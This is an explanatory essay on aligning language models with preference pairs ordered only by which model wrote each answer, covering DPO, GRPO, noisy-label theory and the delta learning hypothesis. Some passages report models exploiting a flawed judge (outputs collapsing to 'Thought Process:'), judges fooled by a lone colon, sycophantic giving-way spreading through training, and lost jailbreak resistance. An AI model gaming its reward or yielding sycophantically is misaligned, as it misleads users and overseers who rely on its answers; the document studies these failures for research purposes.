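# Aligning models with comparisons that are right only on average

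## What it means for training evidence to be right only on average

A language model first learns to predict text, and later training adjusts how it answers requests. Much of that later training uses preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Training on a pair makes the model favor answers like the chosen one. Normally a person, or a strong model acting as judge, reads both answers before marking them.

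In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built comparisons without using a judge. They took the 271,000 prompts used for Tülu 3, an openly documented language model, and had two small models answer each one. The larger had 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and the smaller had 1.5 billion. They marked the larger model's answer as chosen every time, without anyone reading either answer.

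Some of those pairs are wrong, because a smaller model sometimes gives the better answer. Geng and colleagues later had GPT-4o, a much stronger model, judge the same pairs, and its judgments matched the ordering by size in 80.5% of them. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, so the remaining fifth is only a rough estimate of how many pairs were backwards. Even with these errors, training on the whole set improved an 8-billion-parameter model about as much as training on the original, judged data had.

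A pair like this, in which each answer is marked chosen or rejected based only on its source, is a source-ordered pair. It relies on an average ordering, meaning that one source's answers are better than the other's on average, though not in every pair. The quality gap is the average difference in quality between chosen and rejected answers. The flip rate, ε, is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer is worse than the rejected one.

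The quality gap can favor the rejected answers even when the flip rate is low. Suppose the chosen answer is better by one point in 90 pairs and worse by ten points in another 10. The flip rate is only 10%, but the chosen answers are worse by a tenth of a point on average. Standard training methods use only the marks showing which answer was chosen, not the sizes of the differences, so they count a large error the same as a small one.

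### How it differs from a judgment or a score

Judged pairs are noisy, as source-ordered pairs are, because judges often disagree. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analyzed 10,461 comparisons, each marked by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the comparisons. Even when both experts agreed and both crowdworkers agreed, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data automatically, reports nearly 80% agreement between human annotators, compared with 60–75% in earlier work.

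Judged comparisons are also often right only on average. In Jha's data, the expert marks and the crowd marks put the six models in the same order, despite disagreeing about many single items. That agreement was partly due to luck and to how far apart the models were. Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range, switching between the two groups of annotators would change the order with probability 0.86.

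A judge's label depends, however imperfectly, on the two texts, while the label on a source-ordered pair depends only on which model wrote each text. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's, whatever the quality. This annotator is wrong whenever GPT-3.5's answer is better, so the flip rate is the share of prompts on which that happens. Reading the answers more carefully would not lower it.

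An absolute score rates one answer rather than comparing two. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o gave the chosen answers in the original Tülu 3 data an average of 4.44 and the 3-billion-parameter model's answers an average of 3.98. Scores like these can be used to compare answers across prompts and can show that an answer is good enough to copy. A source-ordered pair can't do either, because both of its answers may be excellent or both may be useless.

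### How a model learns from answers

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given answers. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, training lowers $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to that answer. This pushes up the probability of every answer in the data, good or bad, so SFT needs answers that are good in absolute terms.

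Geng and colleagues showed the contrast with a deliberately silly measure of quality, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Their starting model wrote 5.9 headings on average. This fell to 4.4 after SFT on answers with three headings, but rose to 81.1 after preference training on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two. The pairs trained the model to write more headings without indicating how many were enough. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports a similar split for mathematical reasoning, where imitating a weak model's answers hurt performance and preference training on them helped.

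Preference training needs some account of how marks relate to quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of preferring one answer depend only on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means the judge prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Bradley-Terry therefore already allows for mistakes, and makes them more likely when the answers' rewards are close. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the absolute level of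 reward.

One could fit a separate reward model to the marks and then train the language model to earn high reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate model. They started from the standard goal of earning high reward without straying too far from a starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible model for that goal gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when Bradley-Terry subtracts one reward from the other, and what remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO). Write $g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for how far training has raised the log-probability of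 an answer. The loss is then:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(z)\big], \qquad z = \beta\,\big(g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big)$$

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one (for "winner" and "loser").
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the reference model, is usually a frozen copy of the same model as it stood after SFT.
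- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the reference model holds the trained model back. A larger $\beta$ means less drift.

The margin $z$, the quantity inside $\sigma$, measures how much more the trained model favors the chosen answer $y_w$ over the rejected answer $y_l$ than the reference model does. Each training step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight of $\sigma(-z)$. At the start, the two models are identical, so $z$ is 0 and every pair has a weight of one half. A backwards pair then has as much weight as a correct one but pushes the model in the wrong direction, and the hope is that correct pairs outnumber backwards ones.

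For source-ordered pairs, the best-fitting reward is the logarithm of how many times more likely the chosen source was than the rejected source to write the answer, as Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. A model that fits these pairs as well as possible therefore learns to tell the two sources apart, and learns about quality only to the extent that the sources differ in it.

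DPO usually works from a fixed collection of answers. Reinforcement learning works from answers that the model writes during training, and a common version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ answers (64 in that work), and a reward model or an automatic checker gives each a reward $r_i$. The training signal for answer $i$ is its advantage:

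$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, which measures their spread. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends only on how an answer compares with the others for the same prompt. Suppose the model writes eight answers and the checker gives 1 to the two correct ones and 0 to the rest. The correct answers get an advantage of about 1.73 and the others −0.58. If the checker also accepts one wrong answer, that answer's advantage rises from −0.58 to 1.29 and the correct answers' advantage falls to 1.29, so the mistake both reinforces a wrong answer and weakens the reinforcement of the correct ones. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the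 model learns nothing from that prompt.

A checker's false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of right answers it rejects. A checker that compares strings, for example, may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites language-model judges that can be made to approve an answer consisting of a single colon. It also cites measurements on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, where a rule-based checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives. A language model used as the checker had a false-negative rate of 16.2% and a false-positive rate of 33.6%. A flipped preference pair combines both errors, because it rewards the worse answer and penalizes the better one.

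### Why anyone relies on such evidence

Part of the reason is money. GPT-4o's judgments for the Tülu 3 data cost about 10,000 US dollars, or roughly four cents a prompt. A large laboratory can afford that, but judgments cost far more when a specialist has to spend an afternoon on each answer. Rafailov and colleagues note that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. Ordering answers by their source costs even less than having a judge compare them.

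There may also be too few models to supply answers for a judge to compare. *Olmo 3* (2025), an open family of models, needed preference pairs with long written-out reasoning, but too few open models produced such reasoning to provide the varied pool of answers that a judge normally picks from. Further SFT on answers from one of those models, Qwen3 32B, made the Olmo model worse. *Olmo 3* instead paired those answers with answers from the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B on 200,000 prompts, marked the larger model's answers as chosen, and trained on the pairs with DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) used the same two models in the same roles, with a variant of DPO.

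For alignment, the more important reason is that the judge can't reliably assess some answers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes Bowman and colleagues, who define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding from a set of test results whether a model is safe. Adding reviewers helps little on such tasks because they tend to miss the same things. Training on their approval makes the problem worse, because the errors that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

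People can sometimes know what is true on average without knowing what is true in a single case. Hospital records can show that one surgeon's patients do better than another's, even though nobody can tell whether the other surgeon would have prevented a particular death. Similarly, a developer may have good reason to think one model's research reports are sounder on average than another's without being able to grade any single report.

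The belief that a 3-billion-parameter model outperforms a smaller one from the same family rests on tests with known answers. On a task where nobody can check any output and no later outcome shows which output was better, the average ordering is an extrapolation from tasks that people can check. If that extrapolation is wrong, collecting more pairs only trains the model more firmly in the wrong direction.

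### Bias, variance and exploitation

Even when comparisons are right on average, training can go wrong through bias, which here means errors that do not cancel. Suppose a teacher gives a pupil pairs of essays, one by a final-year student and one by a first-year, and says only that the older student's is better. If the older students all write in ink and the younger ones in pencil, the pupil may conclude that good essays are written in ink, and more pairs like these would strengthen that belief. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) make the same point about models in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. When the same two models write every pair, a difference in their style predicts which response is marked as better, however large the dataset grows.

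This kind of bias can arise without any flipped pairs. Blank and colleagues measured how often a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model dropped a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during the DPO stage, mostly because of the source-ordered pairs, in which the larger model that wrote the chosen answers was far more prone to this than the model that wrote the rejected ones. None of the pairs openly showed the behavior. Perfect quality labels would not have helped, since the larger model could have written the better answer in every pair and still passed on its tendency to give way.

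Variance is a problem when the set is too small for its errors to cancel. A football team that wins 60% of its matches against a rival will still lose a best-of-five series about 32% of the time (leaving out draws). Over 101 matches, it would lose more than it won only about 2% of the time. Preference pairs behave in much the same way when their errors are independent. The closer the two sources are in quality, the more pairs it takes to tell which is better.

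Exploitation happens when the model learns to cause the errors itself. For example, an examiner who gives illegible answers the benefit of the doubt makes few errors in the first year, because few answers are illegible. Once students notice, their handwriting gets worse, and an error that was rare when the school checked the marking now determines who passes. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against a judge that overrated stock opening phrases. By the end, 94.26% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

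Exploitation starts from a bias that grows during training. Reinforcement learning is especially prone to this because the model keeps writing new answers and the checker keeps rewarding them. A fixed set of pairs doesn't reward new ways of exploiting the bias, but it can still push the model to exaggerate whatever the chosen answers had in common, as happened with the model with 81 headings. An error rate measured before training is therefore weak reassurance, because it describes the answers the model used to write.

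## The condition under which errors cancel

Researchers on noisy labels worked out when errors cancel in a setting simpler than preference training. Suppose there are two sets of answers, A and B. A share $a$ of the answers in A are good, and a smaller share $b$ of the answers in B are good. Nobody has judged the individual answers, so the learner knows only which set each one came from. It treats every answer in A as good and every answer in B as bad, although each set contains some answers of the other kind. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) analyzes this problem under the name mutually contaminated distributions.

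### The ranking identity

Suppose a model gives every answer a numerical score. Its clean ranking score, $R$, is the chance that it scores a random good answer above a random bad one, with a tie counting as half. This is also called the AUC, or area under the ROC curve. A perfect ranking has an $R$ of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average. We can't measure $R$ here because we don't know which answers are good, but we can measure $R_{AB}$, the chance that the model scores a random answer from set A above a random answer from set B.

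To connect the two quantities, draw one answer from each set. There are four possible outcomes:

| Answer from A | Answer from B | How often | If $a$ = 0.7 and $b$ = 0.6 | Chance that A's answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | bad | $a(1-b)$ | 0.28 | $R$ |
| bad | good | $(1-a)b$ | 0.18 | $1-R$ |
| good | good | $ab$ | 0.42 | ½ |
| bad | bad | $(1-a)(1-b)$ | 0.12 | ½ |

When both answers are good, or both are bad, neither set has an advantage, so the chance is one half. Multiplying each frequency by its chance and adding up the rows gives $R_{AB}$. Subtracting one half removes the rows in which the answers are equally good, and leaves

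$$R_{AB} - \tfrac12 = \big[a(1-b) - (1-a)b\big]\big(R - \tfrac12\big) = (a-b)\big(R - \tfrac12\big)$$

If the shares of good answers in the two sets are 0.7 and 0.6, a model with a clean ranking score of 0.9 has an observed score of 0.28 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 + 0.42 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.54. The model is 0.4 better than chance at telling good answers from bad ones, but its observed score is only 0.04 above chance, a tenth of that advantage.

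The factor $a-b$ is also the share of pairs in which A's answer is better minus the share in which it is worse, here 0.28 − 0.18. So the flip rate is 18%, and another 54% of pairs have no difference to learn from. Among the pairs that do have one, 39% are backwards. The errors still cancel, in the sense that each backwards pair offsets one correct pair, leaving a surplus of correct pairs.

Because $a-b$ is positive, a higher observed score always means a higher clean score. A model with a clean score of 0.8 would have an observed score of 0.53, and a perfect model would have 0.55. So the model that is best at ranking set A above set B is also the best at ranking good answers above bad ones. The errors do shrink the signal, so it takes more data to detect.

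Physicists use the same fact. At the Large Hadron Collider, jets (sprays of particles) can start from a quark or from a gluon, and real jets arrive without labels. Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017), in *Classification without labels*, proposed training a classifier to tell apart two samples with different shares of quark jets, and then using it unchanged to tell quark jets from gluon jets. Their proof applies equally to answers. Let $L(x)$ be how many times more common an answer $x$ is among good answers than among bad ones. Ranking answers by $L$ is the best ranking possible. The corresponding ratio for the two sets is

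$$\frac{p_A(x)}{p_B(x)} = \frac{a\,L(x) + (1-a)}{b\,L(x) + (1-b)}$$

where $p_A(x)$ and $p_B(x)$ are the probabilities of drawing $x$ from each set. This ratio rises whenever $L$ rises, as long as $a$ is larger than $b$. With shares of 0.7 and 0.6, an answer nine times as common among good answers as among bad ones is 1.14 times as common in set A as in set B. One that is nine times as common among bad answers has a ratio of 0.81. However good or bad an answer is, the ratio stays between 0.75 and 1.17, but the order never changes.

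This matters for DPO because the best-fitting reward for source-ordered pairs is the logarithm of the same ratio. If both sources meet the conditions of this setting on every prompt, that reward ranks all answers to a prompt correctly. The result assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit the reward exactly. When a model can only approximate the reward, pairs of equally good answers can shift the solution unless the loss is symmetric, as Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) showed in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*.

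A correct ranking doesn't show where good answers end and bad ones begin. Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved in *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier* that one unlabeled set is generally not enough to estimate how often a classifier is wrong, which depends on where it draws that line. Two sets are enough if one also knows the share of good items in each set and in the population where the classifier will be used. These shares can't be found from the answers alone, because two sets that are 70% and 60% good by one standard could equally be pure samples of two other kinds of answer, "the kind found in A" and "the kind found in B". Ranking doesn't require knowing any of the three shares, only that $a$ is larger than $b$. That suits preference training, which also learns only from which of two answers is better.

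### What the two sets must have in common

The one-half in the last two rows of the table depends on sets A and B differing only in their shares of good and bad answers. The good answers in A must look like the good answers in B, and the bad answers must also look alike across the sets. Scott and Zhang (2020), in *Learning from Label Proportions*, state this condition for any number of sets. The shares may vary, but the distributions of good and bad items must be the same in every set.

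Small violations of the condition can do a lot of damage when the quality gap between the sources is small. Suppose 70% of source A's answers are good, compared with 60% of source B's. Suppose also that A tends to write longer answers, good and bad alike, so that its answer is the longer one in 60% of pairs, and that length has nothing to do with quality. A model that ranks perfectly by quality alone puts A's answer first 55% of the time, counting ties as half. A model that ranks by length alone does so 60% of the time, so length is the better way to tell the sources apart, even with a million pairs. If 90% of A's answers and 40% of B's were good, ranking perfectly by quality would put A's answer first 75% of the time, and length would be the weaker clue, though a model could still use both.

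Good answers don't all have to resemble one another. *Clustering Unclustered Data* (du Plessis and Sugiyama, 2013) compares methods that look for natural clusters with methods that compare two sets containing different shares of each class. One test problem was to separate healthy from diseased thyroids. A diseased thyroid may be overactive or underactive, so the diseased cases can form two groups, which may mislead a clustering method. Comparing the sets avoids this difficulty because both kinds of disease are more common in the set with a larger share of diseased patients. Similarly, a correct proof and a well-judged refusal can both count as good answers, provided that each kind's share of the good answers is the same in both sources.

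Two language models will not meet the assumption exactly, because each has characteristic phrasing that appears in both its good and bad answers. The size of the problem is harder to judge. In Geng and colleagues' data, answers from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 709 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 777 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In a similar set built from two Llama models, the averages were 779 and 1,041. Geng and colleagues suspect that the smaller models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. If that explains the whole difference, the extra length is a symptom of bad answers and does not violate the assumption. But if the larger model also writes shorter good answers, length reveals which model wrote an answer even when quality is equal, and training will reward shorter answers regardless of quality.

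### Why the direction has to come from outside the data

The comparison between the sets also depends on knowing which set is better, and we can't tell this from the answers alone. If we swap the labels "good" and "bad" in the sets with 70% and 60% good answers, set A has 30% "good" answers and set B has 40%, but the answers themselves are the same. Du Plessis and Sugiyama's method therefore divides items into two classes without naming them. Since they couldn't know which class was which, they tested the method by counting the share of items it got wrong or the share it got right, whichever was smaller.

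If a developer has the direction wrong, $a-b$ is negative, and the model with the highest observed score has the lowest clean score. The developer has to determine the direction from another source, such as tests with known answers.

The experiment with bold section headings shows how the direction of the gap affects the model. Training on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two had made the model write far more headings. When Geng and colleagues reversed the preferences, the average fell from 5.9 headings to 1.1. When both answers had three headings, so there was no gap, the average barely changed, ending at 6.1.

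Which source is better also depends on the quality being measured. The larger Qwen model did better than the smaller one on most of Geng and colleagues' capability tests, and it refused openly harmful requests more often. But it was easier to jailbreak, or trick into answering requests it should refuse. Its average score on three tests of jailbreak resistance was 57.6, against 71.1 for the smaller model. So the pairs that had the right direction for mathematics had the wrong one for jailbreak resistance. The 8-billion-parameter model's resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after it was trained on them.

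Geng and colleagues conjecture that the reversed ordering contributed to this fall, but it can't be the whole explanation. The score also fell to 82.0 when they trained on answers from a pair of Llama models in which the larger one was more resistant, and to 79.1 with the original judged data. All these sets used nearly the same prompts, which Geng and colleagues suspect did little to bring out differences in safety. The reversed ordering may account for the extra loss with the Qwen pairs, though nobody has isolated its effect.

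### Why cancelling over the whole dataset is not enough

The jailbreak case raises a more general problem. A dataset can look sound by its overall flip rate even when most pairs for one kind of prompt are wrong. Suppose 80% of the prompts are ordinary questions with a flip rate of 0.2, and the other 20% are jailbreak attempts with a flip rate of 0.8. The overall flip rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.32, so more than two thirds of the pairs are right.

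The correct pairs about ordinary questions would cancel the errors about jailbreak attempts only if the model couldn't tell the two apart. It would then learn one rule for both, and that rule would favor the better answer everywhere because most of the pairs are correct. If the model can tell them apart, it learns to favor the better answer on ordinary questions and the worse one on jailbreak attempts, because four out of five jailbreak pairs reward the worse answer.

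Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, derived the exact condition for labels whose flip rate varies from case to case. Let $x$ be a prompt with two answers, and let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that the first answer is truly the better one. If the marks on such a pair are backwards with probability $\varepsilon(x)$, the probability $\bar\eta(x)$ that the first answer carries the mark "chosen" satisfies

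$$\bar\eta(x) - \tfrac12 = \big(1 - 2\varepsilon(x)\big)\big(\eta(x) - \tfrac12\big)$$

This has the same form as the ranking identity, but it applies to each case separately. The factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is 0.6 for ordinary questions, so the signal is weaker but points the right way, while for jailbreak attempts it is −0.6, which makes the signal just as strong in the wrong direction. If the flip rate is below one half in every case, the best classifier for the marks is also the best classifier for the truth, but an average below one half does not guarantee this.

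A developer watching the usual training statistics would see nothing wrong. In this example, a model that always favors the better answer agrees with 68% of the marks, while one that favors the worse answer on jailbreak attempts agrees with 80%. The second model would also agree more often with the marks on new pairs from the same two sources, even though it favors the better answer on only 80% of prompts, compared with 100% for the first.

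Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan's proof assumes a learner that can represent any rule. Real models can't, so in practice whether errors cancel depends on which kinds of case a particular model can distinguish and has enough training to treat differently. A more capable model can presumably distinguish more of them, so a dataset that improved a small model might also teach a larger one the local reversals. In the extreme, a model might recognize the author of every answer from its style. Each backwards pair would then be a distinguishable case with a flip rate of 1, and the model would learn to favor one source regardless of the quality of its answers. Differences in style between the two sets of answers therefore cause the same problem as reversals on some prompts, because both let the model predict where the errors fall.

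Unequal gaps do less harm than reversed ones. If source A is better by 30 percentage points on coding prompts and by 10 on history prompts, both kinds of pair train the model in the right direction. Scott and Zhang studied how to combine pairs of sets with different gaps when the shares are known. After each pair of sets is corrected for its errors, the weights that minimize their error bound are proportional to the amount of data times the square of $a-b$. With equal amounts of data, the coding pairs would get nine times the weight of the history pairs. Setting these weights requires an estimate of the gap for each kind of prompt, which a developer who orders answers only by their source doesn't have.

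### Two weak teachers and a stronger student

The ranking identity shows that the errors don't change which ranking is best, but it doesn't show whether a step of training improves a model that is already better than both sources. Geng and colleagues proved a result about this for logistic regression, a simple model that makes yes-or-no predictions from a list of $d$ numbers. In their setting, each input $x$ consists of $d$ independent draws from a bell curve. A model is a list of $d$ weights, $\theta$, and it predicts yes when the weighted sum of the numbers in $x$ is positive. A perfect list of weights, $\theta^*$, produces the right answers.

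Each list of weights can be pictured as an arrow in $d$-dimensional space. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and $\theta^*$, and equals 1 minus the angle divided by 180°. An 80%-accurate student is therefore 36° from $\theta^*$, and teachers with accuracies of 70% and 60% are 54° and 72° from it. The theorem uses the cosines of these angles: $\alpha_0$ = 0.81 for the student, $\alpha_c$ = 0.59 for the stronger teacher and $\alpha_r$ = 0.31 for the weaker one.

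Both teachers label every input. Training raises the log-probability of the stronger teacher's label and lowers that of the weaker teacher's label, without checking either. When the teachers agree, the two effects cancel and the student doesn't change. When they disagree, the student moves toward the stronger teacher's label. Averaged over all inputs, the update is

$$\frac{u_c - u_r}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

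where $u_c$ and $u_r$ are the arrows of the stronger and weaker teachers, each scaled to length 1. The student moves in a straight line in the direction of the difference between the teachers, which we can call $v$. Each teacher's arrow points partly toward $\theta^*$ and partly in wrong directions. The stronger teacher points further toward $\theta^*$, so the difference between them does point toward $\theta^*$ to some extent, even if both teachers are poor.

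It also contains errors from both teachers, and the theorem's condition compares the useful part with the harmful part:

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_v \rangle \;>\; 0$$

- $(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2)$ is the useful signal. It grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets closer to perfect.
- $e_0$ is the student's error, the part of its arrow (scaled to length 1) at right angles to $\theta^*$. $e_v$ is the corresponding part of $v$.
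- $\langle e_0, e_v \rangle$ measures how far these two errors point the same way. It is positive when training pushes the student further in a direction in which it is already wrong.

If $\kappa$ is positive, training for a short enough time with large enough batches improves the student with high probability. The condition does not require either teacher to be better than the student.

The number of dimensions determines how likely the errors are to line up. In two dimensions, an arrow can be wrong only clockwise or counterclockwise. Suppose the 80% student and the 70% teacher are both off clockwise and the 60% teacher is off counterclockwise. Then $\kappa$ is about −0.74, and training makes the student worse even though the teachers are ranked correctly. This happens in one of the four possible arrangements of the teachers' errors. In thousands of dimensions, there are so many ways to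 be wrong that two errors chosen at random are almost always nearly perpendicular, so their dot product is close to zero.

For these three models, the useful signal is 0.096. With 2,000 dimensions and randomly chosen teachers, the harmful term is typically about 0.013. Geng and colleagues guarantee that at least 90% of such teacher pairs will improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions (their formula gives a threshold of about 1,600). As these figures suggest, the true share is much higher.

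Training length matters because the student keeps moving along the same line, and only the first part of that line leads closer to $\theta^*$. Geng and colleagues describe a "sweet spot", whose size we can calculate for this example. Suppose the student's weight vector has length 1 and all the errors are exactly at right angles to one another. The student is most accurate when it has added about 8% of $v$ to its weights, and by 16% it has lost the whole gain. With endless training, it would end up pointing along $v$, with an accuracy of 57%, lower than the weaker teacher's.

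The student reaches 80.2% at its best. The theorem guarantees an improvement, but here it is very small. A student that started at 60% could reach about 62% with the same teachers, because it has more to learn and the useful signal is larger.

The errors in this setting cancel in a different way from those in the ranking identity. Each teacher always makes the same prediction on the same input. On about 17% of inputs in this example, the stronger teacher is wrong and the weaker one is right, so the pair is backwards every time it is collected. This violates the requirement that the flip rate stay below one half in every case. A flexible enough student, trained for long enough, would learn all of these mistakes. The student in the theorem avoids most of the harm because its rule is simple, its training is short, and its own mistakes are unrelated to its teachers'.

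It isn't clear how far these results apply to language models. The theorem's loss pushes equally hard on every disagreement throughout training. DPO's push on a pair weakens as the model comes to favor the chosen answer, and DPO also discourages drift from its reference model, so a DPO-trained model may not overshoot in the same way. The theorem also assumes a single standard of correctness, so it doesn't cover a source that is better at mathematics but worse at resisting jailbreaks.

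The most doubtful assumption is probably that the teachers' errors are unrelated. Geng and colleagues draw the teachers at random, given their accuracies, but language models learn from much of the same text. If they share misconceptions as a result, the harmful term could stay large however many dimensions there are. The relevant number of dimensions is the number of independent ways in which models actually go wrong, not their billions of parameters, and nobody knows how large that number is.

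Geng and colleagues' own experiments also depart from the theorem. The theorem guarantees an improvement that keeps growing with the gap between the teachers, but in the experiments the improvement levelled off once the gap was large enough. And when they paired answers from a 72-billion-parameter model with answers from models of 32 or 14 billion, training made the 8-billion-parameter student worse, even though the larger model's answers were better on average. They suspect that training lowered the probability of both answers, which were both far better than what the student could write. They leave open what a quality gap needs besides size to be useful.

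## Using a stronger and a weaker model to order the pairs

Suppose the chosen answers in a set of pairs are better than the rejected ones, but no better than what the student (the model in training) can already write. Imitating them should hurt the student or at best leave it unchanged. Geng and colleagues hypothesize that preference training on some natural pairs of this kind nevertheless teaches the student to write better answers than the chosen ones. They call this the delta learning hypothesis, where "delta" means the quality gap between the two answers in a pair.

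This is only a claim that such pairs exist. It does not establish which gaps work, how often they work, or what the student learns from them.

### Tests with a known gap

The idea came from a pilot experiment with UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers from many models, scored by GPT-4. Geng and colleagues removed the answers of every model that ranked near or above Llama 3.2 3B on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. They trained a stronger model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the rest. Imitating the chosen answers lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same answers, each paired with a lower-scoring one, raised it to 64.5.

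The bold-headings experiment was a cleaner test because one model wrote both answers in every pair, so they should have differed little except in the number of headings. Geng and colleagues told Llama 3.2 3B to include an exact number of bold sections, checked the count with a program, and collected 16,384 training examples. The jump to 81.1 headings came only from training the model to prefer three headings to two, not from reversed or equal pairs. Imitation raised the count only when the examples had more headings than the model already wrote. Imitating nine-heading answers raised it from 5.9 to 24.6.

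In a sample output with 81 headings, the trained model put nearly every word in bold. The text succeeded by the chosen measure but was close to unreadable.

The next test paired answers from two models that differed in general quality. Llama 3.1 8B and its smaller sibling, Llama 3.2 3B, answered the same 50,000 prompts, and Geng and colleagues trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers. The 8B model had written every chosen answer, so none could be better than what it already produced. Its average score on the eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, with gains on seven of them. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and training it to prefer the 3B model's answers lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain is small and, without error bars, would be weak evidence by itself, but the drop with reversed pairs makes it more believable that the ordering mattered.

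It may seem odd that a model can learn anything from its own answers. The explanation comes from putting the best-fitting reward for source-ordered pairs into DPO's formula for the best possible model. If $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the probabilities that the chosen and rejected sources write a given answer, the result is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_c(y \mid x)}{p_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

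Suppose 10% of the student's answers contain a certain arithmetic slip, compared with 20% of its sibling's, and the two models differ in nothing else. The student is both the reference model and the chosen source. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal solution halves the weight of answers with the slip and multiplies the weight of the others by 0.9/0.8. The slip's share falls to about 4.7%, lower than in either source. Real training stops well short of this solution, but it still moves the student further from its sibling in whatever ways they already differ. Any habit that is more common in the chosen source therefore becomes more common in the student, whether it is good or bad.

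### Replacing the judge at full scale

The main experiment tested whether such pairs could replace the judged Tülu 3 data, whose answers came from many strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more. The student was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 before preference training. Geng and colleagues used answers from the Qwen models with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters and from two other pairs of small models. After they removed duplicate prompts, each set had 264,806 pairs. Generating the answers took about 6% of the original computation.

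| Preference data | Chosen source's own average | Student's average on 11 benchmarks | Student's average on 6 safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | – | 57.2 | 93.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 92.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 89.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 85.5 |
| Original set, judged by GPT-4o | many strong models | 63.0 | 87.3 |

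The best source-ordered set beat the judged data by 0.4 points, but that lead means little because Geng and colleagues reported the best of five random seeds, as the Tülu 3 team also does. About a third of the total gain came from AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges the answers. Without that test, both datasets improve the student by between 4.3 and 4.4 points on average.

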